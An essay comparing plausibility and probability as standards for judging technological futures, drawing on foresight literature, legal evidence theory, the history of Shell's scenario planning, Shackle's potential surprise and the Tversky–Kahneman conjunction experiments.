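# Plausibility versus probability as the standard for judging technological futures

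## What "plausible" and "probable" mean in work on the future

Plausibility and probability are two standards for judging accounts of a technology's future. A probability is a numerical measure of how likely something is. Plausibility is a looser standard. A plausible future is one worth taking seriously, and people who use the word often decline to give odds. The choice between the two matters most to people who must act before a technology exists. A research minister might hear from one adviser that implanted sensors will end chronic disease and from another that they will let governments track every citizen. No ministry can investigate every such story, so the minister needs a way to choose which ones deserve attention.

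Waiting for the facts is risky. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a young technology cheaply but do not know what it will do, and by the time its effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, describes how groups with a stake in a technology form around it and then obstruct control. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, also points to markets, institutions and cultural values, which grow rigid as a technology becomes established.

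Anticipatory governance is an attempt to steer new technologies early. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, describes it as a capacity spread through society to manage such technologies "while such management is still possible", and divides the work into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to inform present decisions. Engagement brings in the public, and integration has social scientists work alongside scientists and engineers. Plausibility enters with foresight, which Guston elsewhere describes as being "of plausible future scenarios".

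A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go, usually one of a set. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, drew on the many existing definitions to assemble a shared one: a scenario is a story about the future that refers to outside forces and should be "possible and plausible". On that definition, an implausible scenario is a badly made one. A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, and later events can count against it. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview of scenario work on climate, energy and law, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts in that scenarios start from plausible assumptions about the future and do not extrapolate the past.

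Many people in foresight think forecasting is impossible for a technology at an early stage. Selin writes that nobody can predict the outcomes of technological change with any accuracy. This situation is usually called deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Governments have largely adopted the language of plausibility that goes with this view. According to *'It's All about What's Possible'*, a conference paper on futures researchers in the German armed forces, plausibility has become a central guiding concept in government foresight over the past decade, but hardly anyone has studied how agencies apply it.

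### The rules of probability

Probability, by contrast, has exact rules. Each event gets a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1. Suppose an energy ministry considers three outcomes for a new reactor design by 2040: wide use, use at a few sites, or no reactor built. If the ministry gives 0.2 to wide use and 0.3 to a few sites, 0.5 remains for no reactor. If someone thinks of a fourth outcome, in which operators build the reactor and then abandon it, its probability has to come out of the other three.

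An insurer can estimate a probability by counting past claims, but a technology that has never existed has no past cases to count. Its probability has to be subjective, meaning that it expresses a person's degree of belief. Subjective probabilities must still follow the same rules as other probabilities, and the standard argument for this uses bets. Someone who gives 0.6 to "a reactor gets built by 2040" and also 0.6 to "no reactor gets built by 2040" should be willing to pay £60 for a ticket on each outcome, where the winning ticket pays £100. Exactly one ticket wins, so the buyer loses £20 whatever happens.

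Researchers can also check subjective probabilities against outcomes across many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they give a probability of 0.3 will occur. A single forecast about one technology is not enough to check calibration.

The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so it can never exceed the probability of A alone (the conjunction rule). A story with five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, has a probability of about 0.33.

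Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which is difficult to produce for new technologies. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that a subjective probability rests on what people know, whereas surprises come from what they do not know and may not know they are missing. In 1981, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other". Derbyshire and colleagues reply that such a category does nothing to stop people from being surprised by what turns out to be in it. That seems right, but their objection concerns failures of imagination more than arithmetic, and a ministry that gives "other" a probability of 0.3 has at least recorded how likely it thinks an unlisted outcome is.

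### Four senses of "plausible"

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that futurists often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and urged them to distinguish between the words, since language is their main tool. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it. In the NanoFutures project on nanotechnology, which Selin describes, the word covered "feasible, realistic, possible, tenable, credible or defensible". Most uses in the literature seem to fall under four senses, and a future can be plausible in one sense but not another.

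In its weakest sense, "plausible" means that nothing rules the future out. How weak that is depends on what counts as ruling it out. *(Im)Plausibility2* (Nordmann, 2013), by Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, sets out a series of increasingly strict standards. Logical possibility excludes only contradictions, such as a circle with corners. Physical possibility also excludes perpetual motion machines. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan breaks no law of nature, but it is technically impossible, given the planet and what people can do. Feasibility also depends on money, law, infrastructure and social acceptance, and at this stage Nordmann rules out a tunnel under the Atlantic. Plausibility is stricter still. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once ran on them, but they are not a plausible form of public transport today. Someone who calls a future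 plausible and means only that physics allows it is therefore using a much weaker standard than Nordmann's.

A more demanding sense of "plausible" requires evidence in favour. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence to be "occurrable", that is, able to occur. They turned the idea into a set of indications and illustrated it with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Under this standard, whoever proposes a scenario must supply evidence for it, and someone must decide how much is enough. The standard still differs from probability, because evidence that something can happen is often poor evidence of how often it does. A ban on private cars in one city would show that cities can ban them, but not how likely Phoenix is to do so. Nordmann holds that even a precedent does not settle whether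 something is plausible, because the world may have changed since. He asks whether an offender's past crime still makes another one plausible after fifteen years of prison and treatment.

Plausibility can also mean coherence with what an audience already believes. Fischer and Dannenberg (2021), in *The social construction of futures*, argue that people construct it together from prior knowledge, and trace it to dominant ideas about the present that have come to seem natural. On this account, a judgement of plausibility depends partly on who is judging. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, expects groups with different assumptions to judge the same future differently, and sees some good in that. Judging a future implausible narrows the set of futures under discussion, but if people argue over that judgement, they can expose the assumptions behind it and so widen the set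 again.

Coherence with existing belief is an odd standard for people who want to prepare for surprises. Intuitive Logics, a common method of writing scenarios, asks participants for the "most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes, on the theory that people consider a wider range of futures when asked what is plausible than when asked what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this on 264 graduates. They showed each participant diagrams of the forces behind house prices in the United Kingdom and COVID-19 deaths in England, with the current figures (a median price of £264,244 and 2,989 deaths a month), and asked for a high and a low value for a date in 2022. One group had to give "plausible" values, another "probable" ones and a third "surprising" ones. The "surprising" group gave the widest ranges on both topics. The researchers found no significant difference between "plausible"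 and "probable" for deaths, and a small one for house prices, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which reached significance only on a one-sided test. The word "plausible" alone therefore had very little effect, though it might have more with a good facilitator, since these participants came from an online panel and had only brief training.

Finally, people call a future plausible when they think it worth deliberating about. Nordmann's phrase is "serious possibility", and he says that "serious" mixes likelihood, consequence and concern. He denies that a large consequence can make up for a low likelihood, as it can in risk assessment, where analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its size. A black hole created at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, but he still considers the idea simply implausible. So in his usage a future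 must first be credible enough, however much harm it would do. That requirement is open to question, because a risk analyst would want to know how small the probability is before dismissing such a large harm.

### Twelve meanings in legal evidence

Lawyers have the same trouble with "plausible", and *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?* (Dahlman, 2024) distinguishes their uses more finely. Christian Dahlman, a legal scholar at Lund University in Sweden, noticed that he used the word himself without knowing whether he meant a probability of 10 to 25 percent, about 50 percent, or 75 to 90 percent. He collected twelve meanings from writing on legal evidence and defined each as a condition on probabilities. Six of them are basic. In the table, H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence.

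| Meaning of "plausible" | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | P(H given E) > 0 | The evidence does not exclude it |
| Degree of probability | No fixed value | "Slightly plausible", "highly plausible" |
| Eligible | P(H given E) well above 0 but below 0.5 | A real chance, short of even odds |
| Probable | P(H given E) above 0.5 but well below 1 | More likely than not |
| Front-runner | P(H given E) higher than for any rival | The best of the hypotheses on offer |
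| Predictive | P(E given H) close to 1 | If it were true, this evidence is what one would expect |

The other six are variants of "eligible", "probable" and "front-runner". Each has a first-sight version, which uses only general background knowledge, and a non-robust version, which further evidence could well overturn.

Nicholas Rescher wrote in 1976 that two competing hypotheses can both be plausible but cannot both be probable. Dahlman replies that this shows only that "plausible" has several meanings. A husband's DNA on his murdered wife's clothes is what one would expect whether he or someone else killed her, so both hypotheses are predictive, though only one can be more likely than not. Two rival hypotheses can also both be "eligible", for instance with a probability of 0.4 each. Scenario writers need a meaning of this sort when they present four mutually exclusive scenarios as plausible.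 The probabilities of the four average at most 0.25, so they cannot all be probable.

Dahlman worries that, in practice, an ambiguous standard will lead judges to treat like cases differently. Suppose judges must convict when the defendant's innocence is implausible, and the probability of innocence given the evidence is 0.3. A judge who reads "plausible" as "eligible" finds innocence plausible and acquits, but one who reads it as "front-runner" finds innocence implausible, because guilt is more probable, and convicts. Two agencies told to prepare for plausible futures could easily diverge in the same way.

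He also concludes that plausibility can be defined entirely in terms of probability, but his evidence does not quite support this. He shows that the uses he came across can be defined this way, and he concedes that there may be others. Nordmann's "serious possibility" looks like one of the others, because it involves consequence and concern, which are not probabilities. Even when a definition sets a clear condition, such as a probability above 0.5, people may have no agreed way to tell whether a technology that nobody has built meets it.

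The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a formal alternative to probability, which grades outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they occurred. Several rival outcomes can have zero surprise at once, and imagining a new one does not make the others more surprising. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, offers this measure as a theoretical basis for using plausibility in place of probability. It fits Nordmann's remark that a plausible event should not terribly surprise anyone if it happens. However, the measure does not divide a fixed total among the outcomes, so it provides no shares for weighing one against another.

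### One claim about AI, judged by each sense

In one sense, a claim is plausible if nothing rules it out, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself or any known law of nature. One claim that is plausible in this sense is that within ten years AI systems will carry out AI research without human help, and that a year later software will do almost all the work people now do at desks.

The claim's two halves are not equally well supported. There is some evidence for the first half, on automated research, because AI systems already write code and run experiments. The second half requires employers, courts, hospitals and tax offices to reorganize within twelve months, and evidence that large institutions can do this with any technology is hard to find. The claim as a whole is not yet "occurrable", because both halves have to come true.

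How well the claim fits prior beliefs depends on who holds them. Engineers whose own jobs have changed within a year may think it fits everything they know, while officials who have spent a decade replacing one payroll system may think it absurd. A labour ministry might still judge it worth a day's discussion, because the stakes are large and unemployment insurance takes years to redesign. The ministry would then be calling the claim plausible although it lacks the evidence that Wiek and colleagues ask for.

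If, to use invented numbers, the first half has a probability of 0.5 and the second half has a probability of 0.1 given the first, the whole claim has a probability of 0.05. It is possible, and perhaps "eligible" in Dahlman's terms, but far from probable. Two officials might still disagree about whether 0.05 is enough to act on, but they would know what they were disagreeing about. They might not know that if both had called the claim "plausible", or if one had called it "implausible".

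The second half also concerns a future world in which AI research already runs itself, and that world is supposed to develop from this one. Nordmann calls such judgements "plausibility squared" because one has to ask both how plausible the event is in the future world and how plausible that world is. His example is arresting people before they commit crimes, which is quite reasonable in a world where police can read minds. He suggests either treating the world as purely imaginary and asking only whether it would be desirable, or restating the claim as an extension of present research that needs no break with the world as it is. He thinks many claims would not hold up when restated this way.

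Nordmann mentions in passing that someone might devise a weighted index to combine the two judgements, and says that without one people can only be open about their assumptions. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.1 gives such an index. He would presumably answer that nobody can supply the numbers. His deeper objection is that the people judging will have changed by the time the future arrives, along with their values and expectations, and they cannot judge from a standpoint they do not yet have. This counts more against estimates of how good or bad the future world would be than against an estimate of whether software will be doing the accounts.

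### "Incalculable futures" and the need for weights

A small group of scholars developed the case for plausibility as a standard in its own right. Selin and Arnim Wiek led a workshop on the concept at Arizona State University in November 2009, according to the *Plausibility Project Workshop* page of the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO). A special issue of a foresight journal followed. Its introduction, *Pursuing plausibility* (Selin and Guimarães Pereira, 2013), calls for a corrective to "mindsets that seek to calculate incalculable futures". It asks whether plausibility might offer a way out of "the pathologies of prediction and probabilistic thinking" and into better decisions. Selin and Guimarães Pereira describe plausibility as undertheorised, and they do not assume that it will rescue policy from its failures of imagination and prediction without difficulty.

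This position seems to involve at least two complaints. The first is that if a future is incalculable, any probability given for it is made up and lends false precision to a guess. The second is that the habit of calculating does damage because it keeps attention on what people can already count. The second complaint could be true even where the first is not.

The obvious objection to judging scenarios by plausibility alone is that decisions depend on how probable they are. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million, would prevent £200 million of damage in one scenario, and would do nothing in the others. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if that scenario has a probability above 0.05 and not otherwise. Officials who buy it act as if the probability were higher than that, and officials who decline act as if it were lower, even if they never write down a number. Knowing that the scenario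 is plausible, in any of the four senses, is not enough to determine whether its probability is above 0.05.

Defenders of plausibility can reply that some choices need no weights. Officials can stress-test policies against several scenarios and prefer one that performs tolerably in all of them. Planners at the oil company Shell came to use scenarios without probabilities in much the same way. Where such a policy exists and is cheap, the objection is much weaker. But often the policy that helps in one scenario wastes money or does harm in another, and then somebody has to decide which scenario matters more. Choosing the scenarios is also a crude form of weighting, because leaving a future out of the test has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

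Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, want to dissolve the opposition between the two, which they regard as infertile. Practice may be ahead of theory here, since *Approaches to anticipatory governance in West Africa* finds foresight processes there that mix approaches and assess probable or plausible futures to reduce risk. One obvious compromise is to give a range. An analyst who cannot defend 0.05 may be able to defend "somewhere between 0.02 and 0.2", which is imprecise but more informative than "plausible". The officials still could not decide from the range whether to buy the safeguard, because the threshold falls inside it. But they would learn that the decision depends on evidence they do not yet have, and that a safeguard at a tenth of the price would be worth buying at any probability in the range.

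## Shell's oil scenarios and the refusal to attach probabilities

The practice of offering several plausible futures without assigning them probabilities spread largely from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite an American government report estimating that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. The definition of scenario planning has hardly changed since. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe planners as developing a few plausible, contrasting scenarios.

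Shell turned to scenarios after its planners lost faith in forecasts. In 1965 the company introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, which planned the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead. The economist Pierre Wack later directed the team whose scenarios replaced it. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that managers had unconsciously designed the old system for a world of "more of the same".

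Shell's internal studies in the late 1960s suggested that most of the extra oil consumers wanted would have to come from the Middle East, where governments had good reasons to hold production down. Wack was then at Shell's French company, trying out a method from the work of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who wrote imaginary accounts of how wars might start. Wack combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to produce four futures. Managers learned little from them, because everyone already knew that both things were uncertain.

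Wack learned to separate what is uncertain from what is "predetermined". For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that. The high water is predetermined because the rain has already fallen. He wanted planners to look for developments in the oil market that past events had already determined in the same way.

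### The scenarios of 1971 to 1973

Shell's first company-wide scenarios, in 1971, covered business as usual, a tripling of the tax that producing governments took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Wack admits that top managers found nothing in them to act on. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history that draws on Wack's papers and British government archives, Turnbull (2022) agrees that the presentation led to little action, though he counts three scenarios where Wack lists four.

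The planners then asked what the government of each exporting country would want. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But the Saudis could not usefully spend the revenue from that much oil, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than dollars in a bank. In September 1972 Wack's team presented six new scenarios in two families.

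| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply fails to meet demand around 1975, and private enterprise deals with the shortage |
| A2 | The same shortage, and governments intervene |
| A3 | The same shortage, with no solution and an energy crisis |
| B1 | About ten years of low growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and the world muddles through |
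| B3 | Three "miracles" provide all the oil anyone wants |

Wack wrote the B family of scenarios mainly to discredit the assumptions of managers who expected business as usual. For B3 to come true, explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil region at once, and producers had to pump as much oil as consumers wanted. There also had to be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would remain. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in three given regions would be below 3 percent.

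By 1973 the planners regarded the disruption itself as predetermined. They dropped the B family of scenarios and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

So Shell's planners did judge how likely their scenarios were. Wack calls the A family of scenarios "the most likely outcome", and writes of the disruption that "we knew it would happen". His team assigned no probabilities to whole scenarios, but it told managers which family to believe and used a numerical estimate to cast doubt on one of the others. It left open when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would respond.

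### What the scenarios changed at Shell

Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, and prices quadrupled. Wack's team had expected the crisis in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In the popular account, Shell had rehearsed the crisis and so came through it better than its competitors.

Wack's own claims are more modest. He reports that after the 1972 presentation top management decided to use scenarios more widely and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But he says that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months that followed. He thinks the 1973 scenarios did better because they addressed managers' deepest concerns, and the embargo convinced anyone who still had doubts.

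Accounts disagree about whether Shell's first scenarios influenced its decisions. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that the scenarios "were ignored" because a small group of planners had not involved enough senior leaders. Derbyshire, relying on Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, reports that they helped Shell decide to cut capacity, which gave it an advantage over rivals. That decision would be better evidence of the scenarios' influence if it came before the oil crises, since a company does not need scenarios to cut capacity once oil is already scarce. Derbyshire puts the decision before the crises in one passage and during them in another.

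Much of the account of Shell's success comes from people who took part. Wack described his own work twelve years later, and Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, also writes from "personal experience". Wilkinson, a former Shell planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation. They think highly of the practice, yet they report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They had every reason to find such examples, which makes their report more credible.

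Historians have since examined the papers Wack left. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios by Wack's successors, and notes that economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the company's official history. She also mentions a 1967 BP study that foresaw producers restricting supply, so Shell was not alone in expecting trouble. In her view, the scenarios served largely to persuade managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained legitimacy through the "thought leadership" industry of the late twentieth century. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook also doubts that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull disagrees, and finds signs of influence in Wack's papers and in the British government's response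 to the energy crisis.

It seems safe to say that Shell's planners had described a supply squeeze led by producers, and that senior managers had heard about it before it happened. It is much less clear whether Shell therefore built fewer refineries or ordered fewer tankers than it otherwise would have. Comparing its orders with those BP and Exxon placed in the same years would help. Even a clear success would not show that leaving out probabilities helped, since the team also did unusually careful research on the oil producers.

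Shell's scenarios became famous, somewhat awkwardly, because people treated one of them as a forecast that had come true. One member of the scenario team recalls replying, "We're not forecasters," when prices rose and colleagues congratulated the team on getting it right. Because the scenario had no stated odds, nobody could have counted it as a failure if the disruption had never come.

### The complete-list argument

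*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, cites Jefferson in reporting that Shell's planners did not assign probabilities to their scenarios partly because doing so requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for a long and open future.

Shell's six 1972 scenarios were not mutually exclusive, because Wack expected West Germany to lean towards the market solution in A1 while France leaned towards the intervention in A2. They also did not cover every possible future. For both reasons, it would not have made sense to divide a probability of 1 among them.

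But planners can ask questions whose possible answers are all known. "Will the Gulf producers cut their exports by a tenth before the end of 1975?" can only be answered yes or no, whatever happens. The argument that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes therefore counts against assigning them to a handful of detailed scenarios, but it has little force against assigning them to a clearly defined event that several of the scenarios share.

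Planners can also reserve some probability for an "other" category. Shackle, the economist who proposed grading outcomes by surprise, objected that each new idea still forces people to mark down the old ones, but this happens only if the reserve is too small. If a planner has reserved 0.2 and a new outcome deserves 0.1, the 0.1 can come out of the reserve and the other probabilities stay the same. But the size of the reserve is a guess, and if it has to be 0.7, planners learn little from the rest of the list.

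Scenarios without probabilities can also omit outcomes, and a company is then no better prepared than if a probability table had omitted them. Schoemaker and Phadnis note that Shell, like many others, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Derbyshire takes another argument from Shackle, about "crucial" decisions. Such decisions change the circumstances in which they are made, so nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Shell could not cut its refining capacity a hundred times and count how often it worked. This rules out probabilities that come from observed frequencies. Derbyshire acknowledges that defenders of subjective probability can answer that a degree of belief does not require repeated trials, and against them he relies instead on the problem of the incomplete list.

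### Do managers plan only for the likeliest case?

Shell's other reason for not attaching probabilities was their effect on managers. Derbyshire, again citing Jefferson, reports that people focused on the probabilities themselves and became unwilling to study futures that seemed unlikely but could do great damage. For example, a manager told that one scenario is 70 percent likely may plan only for that scenario.

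An unlikely crisis can still justify a precaution if the possible loss is large enough, so dismissing it only because its probability is low is a logical mistake. But the argument for leaving out probabilities is that busy people may well make that mistake when given a number.

The evidence is thin and mixed. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to pick the middle one as a best guess, and that from 1989 the team normally offered two. Managers who were given no probabilities therefore supplied their own, on poor grounds. This is an anecdote, but Wilkinson and Kupers themselves favour leaving probabilities out.

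Chermack and colleagues summarise another case, from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team gave the centre's leaders three futures that took account of growing commercial and international activity in space. The team presented the futures as plausible, but the leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, many believing that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote alternatives closer to their existing assumptions. The exercise did have some influence later, according to the study, one of whose authors had worked at NASA for more than three decades.

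Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, argues the opposite of Shell. Stephen Millett ran scenario projects for Battelle, an American research organisation, and then for his own firm. In his experience, executives favour the scenario that interests them most, which often reflects company culture and wishful thinking, and probabilities make them look at likely futures they would rather avoid. Both sides could be right about different managers. A direct test would give similar managers the same scenarios, show the odds to only half the managers, and compare how much each group spent on preparing for the unlikely scenarios. Until someone runs such a test, the claim about managers is little more than a reasonable hunch.

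### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle told Jefferson in a private letter that he saw an "essential unity" between his theory of surprise and Shell's practice. In his theory, a person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. On the scale of surprise, zero means no surprise and the maximum means the outcome seems impossible.

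Suppose a planner uses a surprise scale from 0 to 10 to consider the price of oil in five years' time. She starts with three outcomes, which seem to cover every possible price. A colleague then points out that governments might ration oil and abolish the market price. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability at first | Probability after the fourth is added | Surprise at first | Surprise after the fourth is added |
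|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays between half and double today's | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Price more than doubles | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Price falls below half | 0.10 | 0.09 | 6 | 6 |
| No market price, because governments ration oil | not listed | 0.10 | not listed | 3 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | none required | none required |

The planner had left no probability unassigned, so she has to cut all three of her original probabilities, but her surprise values do not change. Two rival outcomes also have zero surprise, meaning that she sees no obstacle to either. This does not mean that she believes in either. In Shackle's theory, a person believes something to the extent that its failure would surprise them, and she would not be surprised if the price failed to double.

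The rules for combining outcomes also differ. For "or", one adds the probabilities of exclusive outcomes but takes the lower of their surprise values. At first, "the price more than doubles or falls below half" has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0. For "and", one combines the value for the first event with the value for the second given the first, multiplying probabilities but taking the higher surprise value. If nationalisation of Shell's oilfields has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 2 once the price has doubled, the two events together have a probability of 0.2 and a surprise of 2.

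Under the "and" rule, a story with twenty steps, each with a surprise of 2 given the steps before it, has a surprise of only 2 as a whole. Its probability, however, would shrink with every uncertain step. Scenario planners write long stories, and if they used Shackle's measure they would have no warning that such stories need many things to go right.

The measure also gives less help with decisions. Suppose a new tanker would earn £30 million if the price stayed in the middle range, lose £50 million if it more than doubled, and earn £40 million if it fell below half. With the first set of probabilities, the expected result is a loss of £1 million. If doubling had a probability of 0.2 and the middle range 0.7, the expected result would be a gain of £15 million. Shackle has the planner pick out the most arresting gain and the most arresting loss, judging each by its size and by how little it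 would surprise her. Here she would probably pick the £30 million gain and the £50 million loss, and would keep to them as long as neither outcome was surprising. Her decision would then be the same whether doubling had a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, although the tanker would make money on average in the first case and lose it in the second.

Shackle's measure suits a planner who knows too little to divide up a probability of 1. With three outcomes and no evidence, she might give each a probability of one third, which looks the same as a third based on years of data. Giving all three zero surprise is more candid, but it doesn't show how much evidence she has either. Derbyshire and his co-authors borrow an example of a woman asked to bet on tennis matches. In one match she knows both players well and thinks them evenly matched, and in another she has never heard of either. She would give each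 player a probability of 0.5 in both matches. She would presumably also give each player zero surprise in both, so Shackle's measure doesn't show the difference in her knowledge either.

Derbyshire and colleagues draw on the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea of the "weight" of evidence behind a judgement. They suggest that planners rank the main forces in a scenario by weight and build the scenarios around the forces with the least evidence about how they will turn out. This seems useful for deciding what to write scenarios about, but it does not show which finished scenario deserves more money. A planner could just as easily record the weight of evidence beside a probability.

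### Scenarios with probabilities attached

Some planners have used probabilities all along. According to Millett, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market in 1980, but Wilson stopped using them after he joined the research firm SRI International and worked closely with Wack.

Cross-impact analysis, which two of Kahn's colleagues at the RAND Corporation devised, depends on probabilities. In Battelle's version, BASICS, a team chose up to 24 factors, such as oil demand or environmental law, and gave each one two to four possible states in a target year, with a starting probability for each state. Experts then judged how much each state would raise or lower the probability of every state of the other factors. A computer program used these judgements to move each state's probability to 1 or 0, which produced a consistent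 scenario. It then ranked the scenarios by how often they came up.

This method deals with a weakness of scenarios like Wack's French ones, which combined only two uncertainties. But it requires a lot of judgement. With 24 factors and three states each, the experts have nearly 5,000 influences to consider, and about 280 billion combinations are possible. How often a scenario comes up depends on what the experts put in, so it doesn't measure how often anything happens in the world.

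Wilkinson and Kupers describe the founders of La Prospective, the French school of foresight, as concerned more with what should happen than with what was likely. The school's later methods did include probabilities. In SMIC, a method Michel Godet developed, experts estimate the probabilities of a few events, both alone and given one another. A program then adjusts the estimates until they obey the rules of probability and ranks the possible combinations of events.

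Millett's case rests on Bayesian probabilities, which start from a judgement and change as evidence arrives. Suppose a planner in early 1972 assigns a probability of 0.3 to a cut in Gulf exports by 1975. The Saudi oil minister then says, as he did that February, that oil in the ground is far more profitable than money in the bank. If the planner thinks this remark is twice as likely when a cut is coming as when it is not, the odds move from 3:7 to 6:7, and the probability rises to about 0.46. Her colleagues can see both the 0.3 and the "twice as likely", and can dispute either one.

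Millett thinks one of the main benefits of assigning probabilities is that people who give a number have to explain it and so reveal their assumptions. He also repeats the other side's objection that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. However, agreeing that a scenario is plausible may only hide a disagreement about how likely it is.

Millett answers the question in his title "Yes, when...". He recommends probabilities where a team has the time and money, understands Bayesian methods, and works for managers who trust numbers. These conditions help get an organisation to accept the numbers, but have little to do with whether the numbers are any good. Millett draws on more than 100 projects, mostly using methods that his employer or his own firm sold, but he does not compare the probabilities with what later happened, which would have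 been the best argument for using probabilities.

Ramírez and Selin want to do away with the opposition between plausibility and probability. In Derbyshire's summary, they trace it to three "cultural clashes": between qualitative and quantitative work, between people who want to get close to prediction and people who think it impossible, and between those who see scenario planning as an art and those who see it as a science. Planners tend to adopt their own side's view of probability. Ramírez and Selin tentatively propose a wider range of combinations in place of the two camps.

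Planners already use some combinations of this kind. In 2001 Shell's team wrote its global scenarios first, then used two economic models to work out how different patterns of oil and gas prices would affect growth. Chermack and colleagues describe "option games", a method that combines scenarios with financial valuation and game theory. It has been applied to an airport that can expand in stages as demand becomes clearer.

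Wack also combined the two approaches in B3, where he put a geologists' estimate inside a story that had no odds of its own. His team could have done something similar with the A family by leaving the three responses to the shortage without odds, because they overlapped, and estimating the probability of a supply disruption before the end of 1975. This would have given Shell's managers a number to argue about in 1972 without requiring a complete list of futures.

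## Experiments on why detailed stories seem likely

Even an estimate for one clearly defined event can depend on the story that comes with it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman reported in a 1983 paper that one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year.

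Both groups answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. (Both figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than an ordinary average.) An invasion followed by a suspension is one way for a suspension to happen, so it cannot be more probable than a suspension of any kind, but the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high.

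The pattern held for other events. Participants gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22 percent on its own, and 0.36 percent when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students at the University of British Columbia gave a probability of 2.2 percent to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent to a California earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together.

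Each forecaster saw only one question, so no individual forecaster broke the rule. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on an internet forum, points out an advantage of using separate groups. Nobody in the first group could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", as people might if they saw both versions side by side. But the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's average of 0.14 percent was too low. The two averages cannot both be good estimates, but the experiment does not show which was worse.

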